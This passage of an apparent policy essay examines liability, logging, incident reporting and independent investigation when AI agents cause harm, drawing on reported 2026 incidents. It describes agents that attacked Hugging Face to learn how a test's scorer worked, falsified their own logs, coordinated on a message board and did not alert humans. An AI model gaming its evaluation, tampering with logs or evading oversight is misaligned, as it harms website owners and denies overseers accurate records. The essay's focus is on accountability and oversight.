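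None of this establishes whose agent visited the forum. The duty to disclose applies to a defendant in an existing lawsuit, and whether a court can order a cloud company or other third party to help depends on national law. A fingerprint that indicates a 61% probability that the agent was A's might make the claim plausible enough to obtain A's logs. It would probably not be enough to win, because many European courts require a high degree of probability for facts that no presumption covers.

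The directive does help when a supplier conceals its identity by selling through a reseller. If Ines knows who distributed the agent but cannot identify a manufacturer or other liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one. If the distributor does not name such a company or its own supplier within a month, it becomes liable. Her three-year deadline for suing also starts only when she knows, or should know, whom to sue. But her right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if she has not found the company.

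### Provider, deployer and fine-tuner

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to some of the same companies, but a breach does not automatically entitle Ines to compensation. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains that claims for damages still depend mainly on national law. The act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system in its work. A is the provider of the agent and the shop is its deployer. C is the provider of the original general-purpose model and keeps its duties for that model when others build on it.

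B's position depends on how much computing power it used. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a model only if

computing used for the modification ÷ computing used for the original > 1/3

In other words, the fine-tuner's training makes up more than a quarter of the total computation. By its vice-president's figures, Cursor's training made up about three quarters of the total for Composer 2, so Cursor would be well over the threshold if it markets the model in the EU. If B can't find out or estimate how much computation C used, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ calculations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

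The threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger. B could use just 1% of the computing power that went into training the original model to teach it to flood websites. B would then have no duties as a model provider under the AI Act, but it could still be liable as a manufacturer under the product directive.

| Party | Main claim in the United States | EU product liability | Role under the AI Act |
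|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Negligence | Usually none | Deployer |
| Firm A | Defective design or negligence | Manufacturer of the agent | Provider of the agent |
| Firm B | Defective component | Component maker, and possibly manufacturer of a modified product | Provider of a model only above one third |
| Firm C | Defective component | Component maker, unless exempt as non-commercial open source | Provider of the original model |

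The EU made targeted changes to the AI Act in July 2026, mainly later deadlines, some new prohibitions and simpler rules (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The Act still distinguishes providers from deployers. One large group of rules for high-risk systems now applies from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until then, a claimant can't use a breach of those rules to have a court presume that a product was defective.

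### Should several companies pay if the source is unclear?

Ines may know that A, B and C all contributed to the agent but not whose contribution caused the flood. Under the directive, companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so she can collect full compensation from one of them. That company is then responsible for recovering the others' shares.

Supporters of strict liability for developers argue that developers can prevent accidents more cheaply than users, who usually cannot inspect or change a model. Gabison and Xian also give the developers' objection that they cannot predict how customers will use their products and so cannot calculate the risk. Yao warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or drive companies to jurisdictions with more favorable laws.

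Contracts can divide the risk between A, B and C, but Ines never agreed to them. If the contracts made each firm liable only for its own share, she would have to work out the shares, with the least information of anyone. Joint liability moves that task to the companies, which have the logs and can sue each other. The main drawback is that a slightly careless firm may have to pay for a much more careless one that has gone bankrupt or disappeared.

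For chains of agents, Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers consider a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. This would give Ines one company to look for. The presumption would work only if agents recorded which agents they passed work to, so Srinivasan also proposes mandatory logs of every handover.

Joint liability is harder to justify if Ines has a list of ten unrelated companies and only one company's agent visited her forum. Two California cases offer possible models. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the harmful drug her mother had taken. The court allowed her to recover from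 the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

The hunters' case does not fit here, because nine of the ten companies did nothing wrong to Ines. It would fit if two companies' agents had both been flooding the forum and only one had corrupted the disk. If the court divided her $20,000 equally among the ten, companies whose agents had never visited her would pay $18,000 of it. Market share is also a poor measure of responsibility here, because agents differ in how often they misbehave, whereas the drug makers had all sold the same drug.

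Making companies prove their innocence would give them a good reason to keep logs. But it would favour large companies that can afford to keep everything, and a developer of open-weight models could not produce logs of what strangers had done with those models.

A compensation fund could pay Ines without a court having to guess which company was responsible. The directive lets countries use such schemes, preferably without public funding, when a victim can't recover from anyone. European countries already have bodies that compensate people injured by drivers who were never identified. A similar fund for agents would make careful developers help pay for the harm careless ones cause, unless each company's contribution reflected its record.

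## What records, reports and investigators does accountability need?

A court can order a company to hand over only the records it has, so what Ines can learn about Friday night depends on choices several companies made before she had heard of any of them. It also depends on whether anyone had to report the flood and whether someone independent could check that report.

### Records of a run

To reconstruct the flood, an investigator would need these records:

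| Record | What it would help to establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which model to test | Hosting provider |
| Instructions, including standing ones | Whether anybody asked for the flood | Hosting provider and operator |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether this run sent the requests | Whoever runs the scaffold |
| Limits and permissions | Whether there was a cap on requests | Whoever runs the scaffold |
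| Account | Whom to contact | Hosting provider and scaffold maker |
| Time of each action | Whether the run matches Ines's server log | Hosting provider and scaffold operator |

Even a large laboratory's logs can have gaps. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe several defects:

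- The transcripts gave rough start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated computing environments had reset and wiped recent entries.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The agents had found a way to make the log show one command while a different one ran.

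All the false entries the investigators found were small tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". A more careful forgery would have been harder to notice. Software the agent cannot access should therefore write the log.

Investigators could not have explained the attack from a log of the operator's instructions either. OpenAI had told the agents to break into a test program in one specified way. The agents then gave each other assignments on their message board, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Investigators need to know which instructions came from a person, which from another agent and which from a web page.

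The agents themselves had trouble knowing who had sent a message. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their posts with the same kind of digital signature that ChatGPT agent uses on the web. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the sender's name, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

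Developers should also keep the model involved in an incident. Anthropic was able to restart Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI incident to test why it had continued. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

### How long to keep them

By default, OpenAI has kept inputs and outputs from business customers who call its models directly for up to 30 days, to check for abuse. Approved customers can choose to have nothing kept. Thirty days would have been long enough in the case of MJ Rathbun, whose operator came forward after six. If an ordinary customer had run the agents on DSE wiki, however, the records would have been deleted before the researchers published their report, 64 days after the last edit.

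The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but most of its rules for such systems apply only from December 2027. An agent that looks up seed prices would probably never count as high-risk.

Keeping logs longer puts users' privacy at greater risk, because an agent's log can include its user's emails, passwords and medical questions. The logs can also be used for purposes that nobody planned. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

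As a compromise, the provider could delete the text early and keep a much smaller record for longer. This record would hold the account, the model version, the time and a hash (a short code calculated from the text) of each message the agent sent. If Ines supplied one of the nine hundred posts six months later, the provider could calculate its hash and look for a match, even after deleting the conversations.

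The method is fragile, because changing one comma in the post would produce a different hash. It also doesn't completely protect privacy, since anyone with access to the records could test whether a customer had sent a particular sentence. And it would only help to find the account, so an investigator would still need the instructions to judge whether the employee or the shop was careless. The provider could preserve those in full once it received a credible complaint, which is a good reason to let victims complain quickly.

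### What developers must report

Three laws require some developers to report serious incidents to a public authority:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some deception of the developer |
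| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Much the same |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights |

California also requires a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A voluntary EU code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets more exact deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and 15 days for serious harm to property.

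The RAISE Act's duties begin in January 2027, so they don't cover the incidents of 2026. SB 53 was already in force, but it covers very few of them. Its definition of a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The posts on DSE wiki, the false tip to Philadelphia police and the breach of the Medicare portal fell far below those thresholds.

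The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. It injured nobody, so the only category that might fit is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The agents did falsify their logs, and OpenAI had designed the test for hacking, not deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents explained this tampering, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could also dispute that the risk had increased.

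The EU's rules fit the attack better, since their definition covers serious harm to property and the code mentions cyberattacks. However, the act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold. The exclusion might therefore cover most of the agents.

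The public can't easily check whether developers comply. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will anonymise its annual summaries. Confidentiality may encourage candid reports, but it prevents someone like Ines from learning that a developer has reported an incident resembling hers.

None of the three laws requires a developer to notify people harmed by its agents. Data-protection law can require notification, but it places the duty on whoever held the data. If an agent steals personal data from a company in the EU, the company may have to warn the people concerned, but the agent's developer has no matching duty to warn the company.

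This gap is serious because neither of the victims Anthropic reached after its first three incidents had noticed anything. A rule could require a developer to tell an identifiable victim within, say, three days of finding that its agent was responsible, and to give the victim the times, addresses and accounts involved. The developer need not wait until it can explain why the model acted as it did; Anthropic later had to revise its own explanation. The rule should also cover internal tests.

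### Six days at OpenAI

Reports are more useful if someone outside the company can check them. On 28 July, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should ask after an incident. The next day, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test had contributed.

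The investigators found things that no outsider could have learned. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face's log showed what the attackers did but could not have shown why. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

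The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they learned much more in the extra time. On the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators tried to trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

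For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators again picked 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and 6 more to the responsible agent. They discovered that agents had falsified some of the logs only after they had this fuller set.

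This method is a good model for other investigations because it measures what evidence is missing. A company can leave out most of the evidence even when it honestly supplies everything it thinks is relevant.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and the investigators could not rule out that they had been lied to. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". Using several developers' models and comparing their findings would reduce these problems, though OpenAI would have to give the other developers' models access to its transcripts.

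### What the investigation left out

The agreed questions mostly concerned identification and behaviour, and left out much of the information needed to judge OpenAI's responsibility. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how well it had handled the incident or what it planned to change. They also did not examine how the behaviour had developed in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The warnings from late May fell outside the agreed dates.

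OpenAI itself requested the question about the test. The answer was informative, because the test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating. But an inquiry that covers a flawed test and not the company's safeguards will tend to draw attention to the test.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and others were paraphrased. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators said the public version left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

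METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that wanting companies to invite investigators again affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Evaluators with standing access

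In October, Anthropic announced a longer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* says that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication.

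In the first results, such redactions meant that readers learned METR's conclusion but had to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR had spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

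Work with outside evaluators can also bring to light incidents that a company's own search missed, as it did with Anthropic's fourth hacking incident.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have similar access to his company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Their terms differ:

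- Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which models learn from rewards.
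- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. If that rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, the public would have learned nothing from it about the model behind most of the attack.

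Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who traced the wiki agents, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Those messages could matter greatly in deciding who is responsible, because they might show who noticed a warning and what they did about it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

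Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo also can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI against office rumours, but it could also make a worried employee's warning hard to use. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

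None of these assessors is responsible for answering members of the public who ask whether an agent was the company's. They could do this well because they already work inside the company. A future agreement might let them search the relevant logs after an outside complaint and publish a yes-or-no answer, even if the company keeps the logs secret.

### Regulators with subpoenas

Evaluators need a company's permission, while a regulator can compel it to answer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October the agency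 demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi reported.

The FTC is looking for violations of consumer-protection law, such as misleading customers about safety. That covers only part of the question, because the moderator of DSE wiki was not OpenAI's customer, and a company can describe its products accurately while its agents damage other people's websites.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He claims that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). In the suit, he also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls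 it a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

California must still prove these allegations. The case covers the matters that METR and Redwood had to leave out, because the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards is a central question. But it may be slow, and a settlement could leave much of the evidence unpublished.

Both inquiries began with companies that had already admitted incidents. Subpoenas are far less useful when investigators don't know which company to send them to.

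### Public incident databases

Databases collect incidents that would otherwise stay scattered across news stories, but their reliability depends on how well their entries are checked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. On 6 September, two days after the wiki report, its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dated the events to "spring 2024", two years too early. The OECD labelled the text as AI-generated.

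The wrong year could seriously distort an attribution. Someone comparing the agents' habits with those of known models would test models from 2024, and a researcher counting incidents by year would place this one before OpenAI's agents were doing anything of the kind. Readers who see the label will know to be careful, but people who download a database to count its entries may never see it.

The AI Incident Database handled the attack on Scott Shambaugh more cautiously, naming only "alleged" developers. But "alleged" could describe anything from a rumour to a nearly certain conclusion. Transluce's "Model and operator unknown" is clearer because it treats the model and the operator as separate questions, although it gives no probabilities.

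### A common scale of confidence

Governments have more practice at stating how sure they are about who is responsible. In October 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed several cyberattacks on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It assessed "with high confidence" that the GRU was "almost certainly responsible". "High confidence" describes how good the evidence is, and "almost certainly" gives the probability. In British intelligence reports, "likely" means 55% to 75%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

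American intelligence agencies have also published their disagreements. In January 2017 they reported that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidential election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

The obvious criticism of such grades is that readers must trust a government that withholds most of its evidence and may have political reasons for its accusation. A foreign intelligence service is also unlikely to release records that would settle the question. Attributions of AI agents should be easier to check because a developer or hosting provider often has a log that could confirm or refute them.

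A common scale for agents would need a separate grade for each question. A single grade for an incident could hide the difference between a confirmed model and an unknown operator. Three of the incidents of 2026 might look like this:

| Question | DSE wiki | Library and Archives Canada | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it an agent? | Confirmed | Likely | Almost certain |
| Who developed the model? | OpenAI, confirmed | Unknown, OpenAI possible | Unknown, several models |
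| Who was the operator? | OpenAI, confirmed | Unknown | Anonymous, controlled the agent's blog |

The grade for the claim that MJ Rathbun was an agent is based on Shambaugh's estimate of a 5% chance that a human was posing as one. "Confirmed" should mean that a party with the relevant records has said so, and the entry should name that party. With each grade, investigators should also list the alternatives they considered and the evidence that would change their minds. In the Canadian case, that evidence might be another company's admission or a match in OpenAI's logs.

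The scale would work only if different groups used its words in the same way. They could test this by separately grading the same set of past cases before seeing the answers. Outsiders could also check the grades against what companies later confirmed. Of 20 attributions that investigators called "highly likely", 16 to 18 should turn out to be right. This check would be imperfect, because confirmed cases may be easier than the rest.

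A company named in an investigation should have a right of reply. Investigators could send it the addresses, times and text they rely on and give it, say, five working days to answer before they publish. The company would answer "ours", "a customer's", "not ours" or "still checking", and state which records it had searched. A developer of open-weight models might reply that the model was its own but that it had no record of who ran it.

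The company should not be able to block publication, and investigators should not wait to publish if an agent is still causing damage. They should publish any denial beside the accusation, but a denial should not automatically lower the grade, because its value depends on the search behind it. They should also record a refusal to answer without treating it as a confession.

A correction should be as easy to find as the original claim. Databases could give every entry a version number and a date, and send changes to anyone who had downloaded the earlier version. That would help a company that investigators had wrongly blamed and the next person in Ines's position, who could avoid repeating the mistake.
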